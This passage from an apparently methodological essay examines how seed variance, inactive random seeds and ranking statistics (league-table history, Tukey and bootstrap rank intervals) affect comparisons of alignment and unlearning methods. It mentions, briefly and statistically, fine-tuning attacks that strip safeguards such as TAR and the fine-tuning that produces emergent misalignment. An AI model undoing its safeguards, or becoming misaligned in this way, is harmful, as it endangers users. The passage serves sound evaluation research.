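The worst observed run also depends on the number of runs. With a standard deviation of 2 points, the worst of ten runs of a method is on average 1.4 points worse than the worst of three. A ranking by worst run is fair only if every method gets the same number of runs. Otherwise, methods with more runs tend to look less safe.

The averages in TAR's main results can hide large differences between attacks and between seeds. Tamirisa and colleagues report an accuracy of 35.2% on the biosecurity questions after fine-tuning, averaged over 26 attacks and several seeds, compared with 28.1% before any attack. The average would be almost the same if four of the attacks had restored all the lost knowledge and the other 22 had restored none. Their chart of individual attacks is more informative, but each value is still an average over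 three seeds, so one complete success and two complete failures would appear as 42%. Qi and colleagues criticize the averaging in the paper's original version for a related reason. Of the 28 attacks in that version's biosecurity tests, 20 were variations of the same fine-tuning on the same dataset, so the average gave little information about the most effective attack.

Averages are still useful for evaluating safeguards. Qi and colleagues distinguish the security problem from an average-case safety problem, in which an ordinary user fine-tunes a model for a harmless purpose and accidentally removes the safeguard. That user trains once and doesn't select for harm, so safeguards should be compared by their average result or by the share of runs in which they fail. A safeguard that fails in one run out of five also forces an attacker to make about five attempts instead of one. This is a small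 obstacle because fine-tuning takes little compute, but it would be a larger one if each attempt took much more.

### Seeds that do nothing

Repeating a run with a new seed is useful only if the program uses that seed to make its random choices. Tamirisa and colleagues discovered that the Hugging Face component that shuffled their data replaced their chosen seeds with a default value. As a result, their test attacks used data orders already used in training the TAR safeguard. This hid the variation between runs and made the test attacks resemble the safeguard's training more closely than a real attack would.

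The same kind of fault affected OXRL, which Li (2026) built to compare training methods without differences in software (*Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*). OXRL implements 51 methods in one framework, with the same code for loading models, preparing data and scoring results. Li made about 240 training runs on four sizes of the open model Qwen 2.5, from 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. The core of the study compares eight methods across the model sizes, and a second part compares 20 preference-training losses, DPO and variants of it, at 1.5 billion parameters. The main test is GSM8K, a set of 1,319 grade-school mathematics problems, so the results concern mathematical skill and not safety, although developers also use most of the methods for alignment.

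Li first found that DPO scored exactly 51.18% on GSM8K with each of three seeds. Other methods that train on a fixed dataset also repeated their scores across seeds. OXRL uses the PyTorch library, whose data sampler has a default seed of 0. OXRL's code never passed the run's seed to the sampler, so every run saw the examples in the same order. Li calls this a bug in PyTorch, but the omission the paper describes was in OXRL's code.

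After correcting the code, Li retrained 1.5-billion-parameter models with five methods, using three working seeds for each. SFT, or supervised fine-tuning, trains the model on correct solutions. IPO, KTO and SimPO are alternatives to DPO. IPO uses a squared loss, KTO needs only single answers labelled good or bad, and SimPO drops the frozen copy of the starting model.

| Method | Score with inactive seeds | First seed | Second seed | Third seed | Average | Standard deviation |
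|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 54.66 | 53.90 | 55.19 | 53.98 | 54.36 | 0.72 |
| IPO | 52.39 | 52.54 | 52.16 | 52.01 | 52.24 | 0.27 |
| KTO | 51.71 | 51.33 | 53.22 | 48.90 | 51.15 | 2.17 |
| DPO | 51.18 | 49.58 | 49.43 | 48.22 | 49.08 | 0.75 |
| SimPO | 43.44 | 36.85 | 38.06 | 41.09 | 38.67 | 2.18 |

For DPO and SimPO, the score with inactive seeds was higher than all three scores with working seeds. SimPO's was 4.8 points above the average of those three, but it had looked perfectly reproducible because three runs with inactive seeds gave identical results. Repeating runs with inactive seeds is worse than reporting a single run, because it makes a score that may be far from typical appear to have zero error.

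Li reran the experiments with the fault corrected only at 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, so the "±0.0" beside several scores at 7 billion probably comes from that fault. This matters because Li reports that the ranking reverses at 7 billion. The runs at that size used LoRA, whose random initial values should have made the results differ even with a fixed data order. The identical scores suggest that the seed didn't change those initial values either.

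A researcher can check for inactive seeds in a few minutes:

- Record which examples appear in the first few batches under two different seeds. The lists should differ. With LoRA, the initial values of matrix A should differ too.
- Compare the training losses step by step. If they match to the last digit under two seeds, the seed has no effect.
- Start one seed twice. Rounding differences can separate even these two runs within a few steps, so different losses or final scores alone don't prove that a seed works.
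- If the method itself trains against simulated attacks, as TAR does, make sure that the test attacks use other data orders.

Checking the batches directly matters most in reinforcement learning, because the sampled answers make runs differ even when the data order never changes. Readers of a finished paper have less evidence, but they should be suspicious of a standard deviation of exactly zero over several training runs.

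### How large the variation is

The standard deviations in the table are larger than the ones Li printed because Li divided the squared distances from the average by the number of runs, which makes the result too small when there are only three. Dividing by one less than the number of runs, the usual correction, raises DPO's figure from 0.61 to 0.75. Even the corrected figures are rough. If the scores follow a bell curve, three runs with a standard deviation of 0.75 are compatible with a true value from about 0.4 to 4.7 points.

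Suppose a researcher had ranked the methods using only one of the three runs of each, picked at random. SFT would always come first and SimPO always last, since their scores don't overlap with the others'. But KTO could come second, third or fourth, and all five methods would appear in the order of their averages in only four out of nine cases.

At 3 billion parameters, Li made two DPO runs, which scored 16.45% and 12.43%, and suggested that training may be less stable at the larger size. Two runs are too few to support this. Their variance was about 14 times that of the three runs at 1.5 billion parameters, but a standard test with so few runs would require a ratio of 18.5. In the larger table of 20 losses, DPO has a standard deviation of 2.27 points over five seeds at the smaller size, so model size may not explain the spread at 3 billion. That table also needs some caution, because Li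 states that 12 of the 20 losses ended training with identical loss values under all five seeds, yet the table gives all 12 a standard deviation above zero. Identical training and a fixed way of choosing answers should give identical scores.

CU-DPO, a version of DPO that uses graded scores instead of simple preferences, seems to vary much less. *Continuous-Utility Direct Preference Optimization* (Mohsin, Umer and Fox, 2026) reports results from three seeds on each of seven base models. Its main tables give only averages, but these limit how large the variation can be. On the mathematics test DeepMath, CU-DPO gained between 5.6 and 6.4 points on every base model. A seed standard deviation of 2 points would have spread these gains much more widely, and their closeness implies a standard deviation of about half a point. That is surprisingly small for a test with 150 problems, where one problem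 is worth 0.7 points. The scores of the separate runs would show whether the gains were really so similar.

How much a method's results vary between runs also depends on what the researcher measures. *Contrastive Representation Shaping for LLM Unlearning* (2026) added a new component to an unlearning method and ran both versions with three seeds. The component improved the main unlearning score by 0.100, with a standard deviation of 0.003, so one run would have been enough to see the benefit. A second test measured how much of the forgotten material came back when an attacker fine-tuned the model. The improvement was almost the same, 0.101, but the standard deviation was 0.032, about ten times as large. Like the tests of RepNoise and TAR, this one adds another round of training after the method has finished, which introduces more randomness.

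Which stage of training the researcher repeats also matters. *Enhanced Masked Diffusion Unlearning* (2026) repeated the unlearning stage three times on each of two models and found small standard deviations, such as 0.008 around a score of 0.794 for knowledge the model should keep. The paper concludes that its results come from the method and not from a lucky run. *On the importance of multiple training seeds for evaluating machine unlearning* (2025) instead varied the seed of the earlier training, in which the model learned the material it would later have to forget. It trained five such models and applied each unlearning method once to each. For some methods, including one that trains the model in reverse on the unwanted data, the results covered nearly the full range of possible outcomes.

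Part of that range comes from the measure of forgetting, which is a p-value from a test comparing the model with one that never saw the data. Even if unlearning worked perfectly, this p-value would be equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. But the models' general usefulness, which isn't measured by a p-value, also varied widely. Repeating only the unlearning stage therefore can't show how a method will perform on another copy of the starting model.

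Reinforcement learning from human feedback has the same weakness, since it starts by training a reward model. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) trained ten reward models on the same data and measured uncertainty by the variance of their rewards for the same answer. If a researcher trains one reward model and repeats only the reinforcement learning, every run is affected by the same reward model errors, so the spread between runs does not reflect them.

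Scores for particular behaviours may vary more than scores for general ability. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) fine-tuned models with three seeds and measured their cognitive biases. Some biases were close to zero with one seed and much stronger with another, while scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, varied somewhat less. The large changes that Pham and colleagues found in single classes fit this pattern, because a score for one narrow behaviour averages over fewer kinds of input. Safety scores are often this narrow, so standard deviations from tests like GSM8K may understate how much they vary.

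*Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) measured how harmful models' answers became after fine-tuning on ordinary instruction data with five seeds. Fine-tuning made the models more harmful in every case, but how much more depended on the seed. In the most extreme case, one small Llama model's harmfulness score was 0.73 with one seed and 0.82 with another.

Researchers who can't afford repeated training usually report only the uncertainty from the test questions. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, the variance between training runs was about twice the variance from sampling the questions. If the same ratio held elsewhere, the full standard error of a single run would be √3, or about 1.7, times the one they report.

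This gap affects research on emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning a model on a narrow kind of bad data, such as insecure code, makes it behave badly on unrelated questions. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) compared eight open-weight models on 13 fine-tuning datasets, with one seed for each of the 104 combinations because additional seeds would have required much more compute. The paper states that its uncertainty estimates don't include the full variation between runs. A model's average over the 13 datasets is more reliable than its result on any one of them, because random differences between runs partly cancel out.

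Some evidence suggests that emergent misalignment doesn't depend much on the details of training. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned one model on risky financial advice and varied the learning rate schedule. They looked for pairs of runs in which one run had learned the bad advice at least as well as the other but behaved better on other questions. The largest difference in behavior within such a pair shrank as they used more test questions, so much of the apparent difference between runs was measurement error. But they didn't compare seeds, and changing the learning rate is a poor substitute for changing the data order, so the variation in emergent misalignment between seeds remains largely unmeasured.

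## What hospital and school league tables showed

Statisticians faced this problem long before machine-learning researchers did, in league tables that rank hospitals, surgeons and schools by their results. Some patients die and some pupils fail exams through bad luck, so each score depends partly on which patients or pupils happened to arrive that year. A published rank doesn't show the effect of this luck, just as an alignment method's rank doesn't show the effect of luck in its training run.

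### Adjusting for intake

The British government has published rankings of England's secondary schools since 1992. In 1990, a New York newspaper printed a league table of hospital deaths after heart bypass surgery, and death rates for named surgeons came out a year later. In *League Tables and Their Limitations*, Goldstein and Spiegelhalter (1996) argued against reading such lists simply from top to bottom. The Royal Statistical Society printed the paper with comments from officials and other statisticians. One commenter, Alison Macfarlane, pointed out that Florence Nightingale had made a similar complaint in 1863, when she wrote that some hospitals had better mortality figures because they discharged hopeless patients, who then died elsewhere.

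A school that admits strong pupils will get good exam results even if its teaching is ordinary. Goldstein and Spiegelhalter therefore wanted every comparison to adjust for intake, meaning the condition of the patients or pupils on arrival. New York's health department already did this for bypass surgery. It used each patient's risk factors to estimate the chance of death, and averaged these chances over a surgeon's patients to get an expected death rate. Then

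risk-adjusted rate = (observed rate / expected rate) × state average

One surgeon lost 3.26% of patients and another lost 2.80%, but the first had operated on sicker people, with an expected death rate of 4.06% compared with 2.61%. Dividing each surgeon's actual rate by the expected rate and multiplying by the state average of 2.99% gives adjusted rates of 2.40% and 3.21%, which reverses their order.

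The adjustment is only as accurate as the patient records it uses. After the programme began, the share of bypass patients with reported congestive heart failure rose from 1.7% in 1989 to 7.6% in 1991. Recording more illness raises a surgeon's expected death rate and so lowers the adjusted rate, whether or not the patients are sicker.

For schools, the usual model has the same form as the sum that splits a method's score into parts. For pupil *i* in school *j*,

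exam score(*i*, *j*) = β₀ + β₁ × earlier score(*i*, *j*) + school effect(*j*) + pupil error(*i*, *j*)

The coefficient β₁ measures how strongly earlier results predict later ones. The school effect is what all the pupils of one school have in common after this adjustment. Goldstein and Spiegelhalter compare the exam results of 21,654 students at age 18 with the same students' results at 16, across 325 schools and colleges. For students in the middle half of the earlier results, the correlation between a school's raw average and its adjusted effect was only 0.59, so some schools with poor raw results did well after adjustment, and some with good raw results did poorly.

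Adjustment doesn't remove the effect of chance, though. These schools had about 67 students each on average, and even after adjustment, about two thirds of all pairs of schools could not be reliably told apart.

### How far a rank can move

Goldstein and Spiegelhalter also wanted tables to show an interval for each rank, which they calculated by simulating many plausible sets of true results and ranking each set. They tried this on 17 of the 87 surgeons in the New York table. The surgeons' adjusted death rates ranged from 1.04% to 5.45%, but they could confidently place only five of the 17 in the top or bottom half of the list.

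An earlier review had found that 46% of the surgeons moved from one half of the full list to the other within a year. If the order had been random each year, about 50% would have moved, so knowing which half a surgeon was in one year gave almost no information about which half they would be in the next. The review attributed the movement to the risk adjustment, but Goldstein and Spiegelhalter thought it was inevitable among people with broadly similar results.

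Deaths after bypass surgery are rare, which makes surgeons especially hard to rank. Fertility clinics' results differ much more. Marshall and Spiegelhalter (1998), in *Reliability of league tables of in vitro fertilisation clinics*, analysed 25,730 treatments begun at 52 British clinics between April 1994 and March 1995. Of all treatments, 14.5% led to a live birth. After the regulator adjusted for patients' age, cause of infertility and previous treatments, the clinics' rates ran from 4.9% to 23.7%. The 95% interval excluded the national average for 18 clinics, which means that many of the differences were real.

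To test how reliable the ranks were, Marshall and Spiegelhalter drew a plausible true rate for each of the 52 clinics from a bell curve around its estimate, ranked the draws, and repeated this 10,000 times. The middle 95% of a clinic's simulated ranks was its rank interval. They could confidently place only one clinic in the bottom quarter and five in the top quarter, although each quarter has 13 places. The table shows some of the results, with ranks counted from the bottom.

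| Clinic | Treatments | Adjusted live birth rate | What the rank interval allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withington | 147 | 4.9% | Lowest rate, but not certainly in the bottom quarter |
| King's College | 1,453 | 8.6% | Certainly in the bottom quarter |
| Newham General | 68 | 13.0% | Anywhere from 3rd to 3rd from the top |
| Bourne Hall | 1,315 | 14.1% | 15th to 36th |
| Southmead | 82 | 21.5% | Sixth from the top, but not certainly in the top half |

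For Southmead and Newham, the reason is that they treated so few patients. Bourne Hall's rate was quite precise, with a margin of about 1.9 points either way by the usual formula, but 17 other clinics had rates within that range. When many scores are close together, even a small error in one can change its rank by many places.

The same crowding makes changes in rank misleading. Sheffield Fertility Centre fell 22 places in a year because its rate dropped by 4.2 points, which chance could explain. Of the 47 clinics in both years' tables, only five changed significantly. The correlation between the two years' ranks was still 0.65, so a reader could learn roughly which clinics did well, but not whether the 20th was better than the 30th.

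### Last year's table as a forecast

All these intervals describe the institutions' past performance, but a parent choosing a school needs to know how it will do in the future. When Leckie and Goldstein (2009) studied this in *The limitations of using school league tables to inform school choice*, the latest results available to parents in England came from pupils seven years ahead of their own child.

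Leckie and Goldstein followed 266 secondary schools, a random tenth of those with complete data, from 2002 to 2007, adjusting for pupils' earlier results and background. The correlation between a school's effects was 0.89 one year apart and 0.64 five years apart. They used the five-year correlation to predict the results of 2014 from those of 2007, which makes the predictions look more reliable than they should, because the actual gap was seven years.

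| | Results for 2007 | Prediction for 2014 |
|---|---|---|
| Schools significantly different from the average | 168 of 266 | 9 of 266 |
| Pairs of schools significantly different from each other | 62.7% | 2.1% |

The number of pupils has little to do with this collapse. Suppose that each school had so many pupils that its present effect was known exactly. If the correlation over time is ρ and the school effects have the same variance σ² in both years, then

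predicted effect = ρ × present effect

variance of the prediction error = σ²(1 − ρ²)

With ρ = 0.64, 59% of the variance between schools is unpredictable. A school's 95% interval would exclude the average only if its present effect were at least (1.96 × √0.59)/0.64, or about 2.4, standard deviations from the average. If school effects follow a bell curve, about 2% of schools are that extreme, close to the 3.4% that Leckie and Goldstein found.

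Leckie and Goldstein (2011), in *A note on 'The limitations of school league tables'*, combined eight years of school results and got predictions only marginally more precise than those from the latest year alone. The correlation between results from different years decays steadily as the gap between them grows, so the latest results already contain nearly everything useful in the earlier ones.

With a correlation of 0.64, the better of two randomly chosen schools today will still be the better one later in roughly seven cases out of ten. That is better than chance, so Leckie and Goldstein go too far when they call publishing tables for school choice "a somewhat meaningless exercise". Statistical significance is a strict standard for a parent who has to choose one school or the other, though a parent could reasonably give more weight to the journey to school than to the tables.

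### Why publish the tables at all

Officials defended the tables at the Royal Statistical Society. Rosemary Butler of the Department of Health argued that the public has a right to know how its services perform, and that publication pushes poor performers to explain themselves and improve. Performance had improved in the areas the health tables covered. Butler also doubted that the public would understand measures of uncertainty, and warned that "if we wait for the perfect indicator we shall wait for ever". John Gardner of the Department for Education and Employment reported that about half of parents in the department's research found the school tables useful, but only about 10% said the tables had a major effect on their choice.

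Goldstein and Spiegelhalter answered that improvement after publication is weak evidence that publication caused it. In New York, the adjusted death rate after bypass surgery fell from 4.2% to 2.7% once the reports began, but about two thirds of the fall came from an increase in the reported severity of patients' illness. Institutions at the bottom also tend to rise the next year without any intervention, because their low rank was partly bad luck. Goldstein and Spiegelhalter knew of only one experiment, a Dutch study then in progress that told a random half of obstetric clinics how they ranked on the use of interventions such as Caesarean sections.

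Foley and Goldstein (2012) reviewed league tables in education and policing in *Measuring success*, when evidence was still scarce. They recommended prominent "health warnings" on published tables and suggested that institutions might avoid some of the harm by using the results only internally.

The two sides are partly arguing about different questions. Publication can put pressure on institutions even if the order is unreliable, so evidence that it raises performance wouldn't show that the 20th school is better than the 30th. The pressure also applies only to what the table measures. England began ranking NHS trusts, which run its public hospitals, in 2025. The Nuffield Trust's *New league tables of limited use to patients* (2025) warned that trusts might concentrate on whatever raised their rank fastest, even if it wasn't best for patients.

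The new tables do include intervals. NHS England's *NHS Oversight Framework* gives the example of a trust that could rank anywhere from 3rd to 90th. But this interval reflects how unevenly the trust performs across measures such as waiting times and finances, not how its results might vary with another set of patients. Readers who assume it shows the latter will misjudge the role of chance.

Critics and defenders of league tables disagree least about using them to screen for institutions that deserve a closer look. In the published discussion, David Draper tested this kind of screening with data from 297 American hospitals, for which reviewers had also rated the quality of care from patients' records. He merged similar hospitals to give a median of 69 patients each. Of the fifth that looked worst by adjusted mortality, 40% were also in the worst fifth for quality of care, compared with the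 20% expected from a random choice, and the other 60% were false alarms.

### Institutions as methods, patients as runs

The parts of a league table correspond fairly well to those of a ranking of alignment methods.

| League table | Ranking of alignment methods |
|---|---|
| Hospital or school | Method |
| Patient or pupil | Run |
| Intake | Base model and training data |
| Adjusted result | Comparison on the same base model and data |
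| Future cohort | New base model |

A hospital patient corresponds to a trained model rather than a test question. All 300 answers on a safety test come from one trained model, so the test resembles 300 examinations of one patient.

*Using League Table Rankings in Public Policy Formation* (Goldstein, 2013) cites research in which primary schools ranked very differently for pupils who started with high attainment than for those who started with low attainment. A single list then describes neither group well. A single ranking of alignment methods has the same problem when there is a method-by-model interaction, such as when a preference-training method helps a weak base model more than a strong one.

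What to adjust for depends on the question. When Leckie and Goldstein also adjusted for the average ability of a school's other pupils, England's selective schools fell in the ranking. This adjustment may be fair for judging teaching, but a parent wants the benefit of good classmates to count, since the child will get it too. The same question arises when alignment methods come with their own preference data. A developer who will adopt both a method and its data should compare the methods with their own data, while a researcher testing whether a new loss function is better has to give every method the same data, as Li did with OXRL.

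### Where the comparison fails

Clinics had between 68 and 1,453 treatments each, while methods often have one run, but a run carries far more information than a treatment. A treatment either succeeds or fails, so with a success rate of 14.5% its outcome has a standard deviation of 35.2 percentage points. If a method's score has a standard deviation of 2 points across seeds, one run estimates that score as precisely as (35.2/2)², or about 310, treatments estimate a clinic's success rate.

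The average clinic had 495 treatments, so a table of single runs can have score errors only slightly larger than those in the fertility table. But methods are often much closer together than the clinics were. The clinics' rates covered almost 19 points, while the true scores of the invented methods A to D lie within 2.5 points. For safeguards such as TAR, a new seed can change the result by tens of points, so a single run is only as precise as a clinic's rate based on far fewer treatments.

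A clinic's own treatments also give it a standard error, which Marshall and Spiegelhalter needed to simulate the ranks. A single run of an alignment method can't provide one.

Rankings of methods are also usually short, which makes it hard to estimate how much the methods truly differ. Goldstein and Spiegelhalter used ten schools from one local authority and estimated a variance between schools of 4.06, with a standard error of 3.2. An estimate from a table of five or ten methods would be similarly imprecise.

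Alignment researchers have an advantage over statisticians who compare hospitals or schools, because they can apply every method to an identical copy of the same base model. Hospitals can't choose their patients at random, so statisticians have to adjust for differences in intake and can never be sure they have found them all. In the discussion of Goldstein and Spiegelhalter's paper, Carol Fitz-Gibbon complained that data on schools were merely observational and called for randomized trials. Starting from identical copies is even better than randomizing. A leaderboard that collects scores from separate papers loses this advantage, so it needs adjustment as much as a hospital table does, usually with less information to base it on.

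Researchers can also repeat a run whenever they can pay for it, and if the code and the base model stay fixed, every run of a method estimates the same true score. A school in Leckie and Goldstein's data had about 190 pupils in a year. It couldn't repeat a year, and its older results went out of date.

More runs on an old base model can't remove the uncertainty about a method's effect on a new one, just as data on more pupils in 2007 couldn't have removed the uncertainty about a school's results in 2014. The same formula gives the prediction error in both cases, with ρ now the correlation between methods' effects on two base models. Researchers can't simply reuse the schools' figure of 0.64, because schools change their staff, pupils and policies over the years, while a method can stay the same when the base model changes. They can estimate ρ for methods only by applying the same methods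 to several base models.

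## Confidence intervals for ranks

A rank interval is a range of ranks built to contain a method's true rank with a stated frequency, usually 95%. The statisticians who studied surgeons and fertility clinics computed these intervals by simulating many plausible sets of true results and ranking each set. Simulation is easy, but the intervals can be far too narrow when several true scores are close together. A more reliable approach is to compare the methods in pairs and count how many are clearly better or clearly worse than each one.

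### From pairs to ranks

Suppose a table has *K* methods.

1. For every pair, calculate a confidence interval for the difference between the two true scores. Make these intervals wide enough that all of them are correct together 95% of the time.
2. For each method *i*, count the methods that are significantly better, meaning that the whole interval for the difference favours them. Call this number *a*. Then count the methods that are significantly worse, and call that number *b*.
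3. The rank interval for method *i* runs from *a* + 1 to *K* − *b*.

The scores of the invented methods A to E have a seed standard deviation of 2 points. If each method now gets 16 runs, the standard error of each average is half a point. Two averages must then differ by at least 1.93 points to count as significantly different, by a calculation explained below.

| Method | Average of 16 runs | Significantly better | Significantly worse | Rank interval |
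|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 74.3 | none | C, D, E | 1–2 |
| B | 73.1 | none | E | 1–4 |
| C | 71.8 | A | E | 2–4 |
| D | 71.6 | A | E | 2–4 |
| E | 67.8 | A, B, C, D | none | 5 |

B's average is as precise as the others, but B has the widest rank interval because the averages of A, C and D are all within 1.5 points of it. With one run per method, two scores would have to be 7.7 points apart to rank one method above the other with confidence. The best and worst scores in the first set of runs were only 6.2 points apart, so all five rank intervals would run from 1 to 5.

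The proof that the intervals are valid takes a few lines. Let *G* be the event that every pairwise interval contains its true difference. By construction, *G* happens at least 95% of the time. When it does:

- the *a* methods counted as better than *i* really are better, so the true rank of *i* is at least *a* + 1;
- the *b* methods counted as worse really are worse, so the true rank of *i* is at most *K* − *b*.

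Both statements hold for every method at once because they follow from the same event, so all the rank intervals are correct together at least 95% of the time.

The argument holds however far apart the true scores are, even if they are tied. If two methods tie for second place, either rank 2 or rank 3 is correct for each. When *G* occurs, the interval for their difference includes zero, so neither counts as better and both rank intervals contain 2 and 3. The observed order of tied methods never stabilizes, however many runs a researcher adds.

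The comparisons also restrict the overall order. *Uncertainty in Ranking* (Rising, 2021) proposes measuring uncertainty by the share of all possible orders that the data still allow. In the example with 16 runs, E has to come last and A has to come before C and D, which leaves 8 of the 120 possible orders. With the single runs, all 120 remain.

### Tukey's threshold

The first step needs a correction because the chance of finding a false difference rises with the number of pairs. If all the methods were equally good and a researcher tested each pair at the usual 5% level, at least one false difference would appear in about 29% of tables with five methods (10 pairs) and about 90% of tables with 20 methods (190 pairs).

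The statistician John Tukey solved this in 1953 with a single threshold for all pairs. The error in a difference between two averages is the error of one minus the error of the other. The largest such error in a table is therefore the gap between the highest and the lowest individual error, whatever the true scores are. Tukey chose the threshold so that this gap exceeds it in only 5% of tables. If every method has *n* runs and a seed standard deviation of *s*, then

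threshold = *q* × *s*/√*n*

The multiplier *q* grows with the number of methods, from 2.77 for two to 3.86 for five, 4.47 for ten and 5.01 for twenty. In the example, 3.86 × 2/√16 gives the 1.93 points.

Those values of *q* assume that *s* is known. A researcher who estimates *s* from the same runs needs a larger multiplier, such as 4.65 for five methods with three runs each. The estimate pools the variances of all the methods, so twenty methods with two runs each can give a usable standard deviation, even though two runs of one method can't. This works only if all the methods vary by about the same amount from run to run.

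Many readers use a cruder test, checking whether the error bars of two entries overlap. Separately computed 95% intervals stop overlapping when the averages are 3.92 standard errors apart. Compared with Tukey's multipliers, this threshold is too strict for two methods, about right for five and too lenient for twenty.

Al Mohamad, Goeman and van Zwet (2018), in *Simultaneous Confidence Intervals for Ranks With Application to Ranking Institutions*, used Tukey's pairwise comparisons to build rank intervals for hospitals. Because hospitals differ in size, the method divides the difference between each pair by its standard error, √(SE_*i*² + SE_*j*²), before comparing it with a common threshold. When all the standard errors are equal, Tukey's intervals for the differences are the shortest possible among single-step methods that give every difference an interval of the same width.

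### One method, the whole table or the top few

Someone interested in only one method, chosen before seeing the results, can use a lower threshold because only the comparisons involving that method have to be correct together. In a table of 20 methods, that means 19 comparisons instead of 190. The resulting interval, called a marginal interval, is correct 95% of the time for that method, but a table of 20 marginal intervals will often contain at least one that is wrong.

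The distinction matters because most readers look at the table first and then ask about the winner, so luck influences which method they ask about. A marginal interval therefore doesn't give them 95% confidence. Simultaneous intervals are all correct together 95% of the time, so they remain valid whichever entry a reader picks.

Another reader may only want to know which methods could be among the best five. A 95% confidence set for the top five contains all of the true top five in at least 95% of repetitions. The set usually has more than five members, and the reader can rule out every method outside it.

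Mogstad, Romano and colleagues (2020), in *Inference for Ranks with Applications to Mobility across Neighborhoods and Academic Achievement*, show how to calculate all three. Their method also starts from differences between pairs, but it doesn't require scores to follow a bell curve, have equal variances or have independent errors. It estimates a standard error for each difference and finds the threshold by resampling the data. It can also run in rounds. After the first round separates some pairs, the method recalculates the threshold for only the remaining pairs. The threshold falls, so the next round may separate more.

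One of their examples ranks five areas of the United States by how well children from poor families do later in life. Jordan had an estimate of 0.413 with a standard error of 0.050, while Albany had 0.331 with a standard error of 0.002. Albany came last, but its rank interval was 4 to 5 despite its small standard error, because Jordan's true value could have been lower. An entry's rank interval therefore depends on the standard errors of nearby entries as well as its own.

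The method's software is the subject of a paper by Chetverikov, Mogstad and colleagues (2024), in *csranks*, which applies it to the 2018 mathematics scores of 37 countries in PISA, an international test of 15-year-olds. Each country tests thousands of pupils, and the standard errors are about 2 to 3 points on a scale where pupils' scores have a standard deviation of about 100. The three kinds of result were:

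- The United Kingdom came 13th, with a marginal interval of 7 to 23.
- In the simultaneous intervals, Germany's true rank could be anywhere from 7 to 24, while Colombia was certainly last, and the intervals for Mexico and Chile contained only two ranks each.
- Twelve countries could be in the top five. Poland, in fifth place, led Switzerland by only 0.3 points.

A decision based on observed ranks can go wrong in the same way. In an experiment in Seattle, researchers classified the top third of the county's neighbourhoods by estimated score as offering good prospects for children, and helped families move to them. Mogstad and colleagues show that chance could explain why a particular neighbourhood was in that third, so the families might not have been moving somewhere better.

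Their guarantee requires large samples, such as PISA's, and five training runs are too few. For small samples, Tukey's method is safer if the scores are roughly normally distributed and vary by similar amounts across methods, because its multiplier allows for error in the estimated standard deviation.

### Why resampling the ranks misleads

Researchers can also simulate the ranks directly, without the comparisons, as Marshall and Spiegelhalter did for fertility clinics. They can draw new scores from a bell curve around the observed ones, or resample the original data, which is called bootstrapping. The OECD, which runs PISA, has used a bootstrap to publish a range of ranks for each country.

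This approach makes the order look much more stable than it is, because chance has already spread out the observed scores. Suppose that 20 methods have practically the same true score. The luckiest will score about 1.9 standard errors too high on average. The simulation centres the method's new scores on this inflated score, so the method seldom lands in the lower half, even though its true rank could just as easily be 20 as 1. Similarly, the unluckiest method seldom lands in the upper half.

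In 2014, Zhang and others published a variant of this approach that tries to make all the intervals correct at once. Al Mohamad and colleagues tested it in the first version of their paper. They simulated ten institutions, each with a standard error of 1, and varied the distance between the best and the worst true score. Each percentage comes from 100 simulated tables.

| Distance between best and worst | Simulated ranks: all intervals correct | Tukey: all intervals correct |
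|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 37% | 100% |
| 1 | 54% | 99% |
| 7 | 84% | 100% |
| 15 | 90% | 100% |

Both methods had a target coverage of 95%, but intervals from the simulated ranks came close to it only when the true scores were very far apart, which is when readers least need an interval. Mogstad and colleagues prove that the simple bootstrap can also fail for a single entry when there are more than two entries, and that its chance of covering a tied entry's rank approaches zero as the number of ties grows.

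Goldstein, Marshall and Spiegelhalter's intervals for surgeons and clinics are therefore probably too narrow, which strengthens their warnings about league tables. The problem comes from resampling ranks. Ranks jump when two scores cross, so their simulated distribution depends heavily on gaps between scores that can't be measured from the data. Mogstad and colleagues also resample, but they do it to estimate the errors in the differences between scores, and those errors behave the same way whether or not two true scores are close.

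### What the intervals generalize to

A rank interval accounts only for the kinds of variation included in its standard errors. Neuhof and Benjamini (2026) demonstrate this in *Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks* with 15 language models on the 57 subjects of MMLU. They used 100 questions from each subject and 100 wordings of the prompt, so each model gave 570,000 answers.

The models were compared in pairs, with Holm's procedure used to correct for the number of tests. For *m* tests at level α, the procedure compares the smallest p-value with α/*m*, the next with α/(*m* − 1), and so on until a p-value exceeds its threshold. It is valid under any correlation between the tests, so it can be used when the models answer the same questions.

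The average scores were the same in every analysis, but the intervals depended on what Neuhof and Benjamini treated as an independent observation:

- With single answers as the units, they could tell all 15 models apart, and each interval contained one rank.
- With prompt wordings as the units, the result was similar.
- With subjects as the units, the intervals overlapped, and three models could be fourth from the top.

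The difference arose because models' relative strengths varied more between subjects than between wordings. In virology, for example, almost all the models were equivalent. The number of units doesn't explain the difference, because the result for prompts held with only 57 wordings. The first analysis does not account for the similarity between answers to questions on the same subject, so its narrow intervals apply only to this particular collection of questions and prompts.

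When computing confidence intervals for the ranks of alignment methods, the sampling unit must be at least a complete training run, because test answers are evidence only about the particular models that were trained. To predict ranks on a new benchmark, benchmarks must be the sampling units.

Neuhof and Benjamini also show how to ignore differences too small to matter. They test whether one model is better than another by more than a chosen margin. With a margin of 2 percentage points, the intervals overlapped in all three analyses, so even the seemingly perfect order in the first analysis depended partly on tiny differences.

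### Twenty versions of DPO

Li compared DPO with 19 variants, scoring each method on GSM8K with five seeds. Only one variant, SimPO, differed significantly from plain DPO, and it did worse. The published averages and standard deviations are enough to calculate a confidence interval for each method's rank.

The pooled standard deviation is the square root of the average of the 20 variances, or 2.58 points. It has 20 × 4 = 80 degrees of freedom (independent pieces of information about the variance), which gives a Tukey multiplier of about 5.18. The threshold is then 5.18 × 2.58/√5, or 6.0 points. The last column shows the results if the same scores had each come from a single run, which would raise the threshold to 13.4 points.

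| Method | Average | Standard deviation | Rank interval, five seeds | Rank interval, one seed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ORPO | 53.89 | 0.60 | 1–14 | 1–19 |
| DPOP | 53.62 | 1.80 | 1–14 | 1–19 |
| SPPO | 52.60 | 1.45 | 1–17 | 1–19 |
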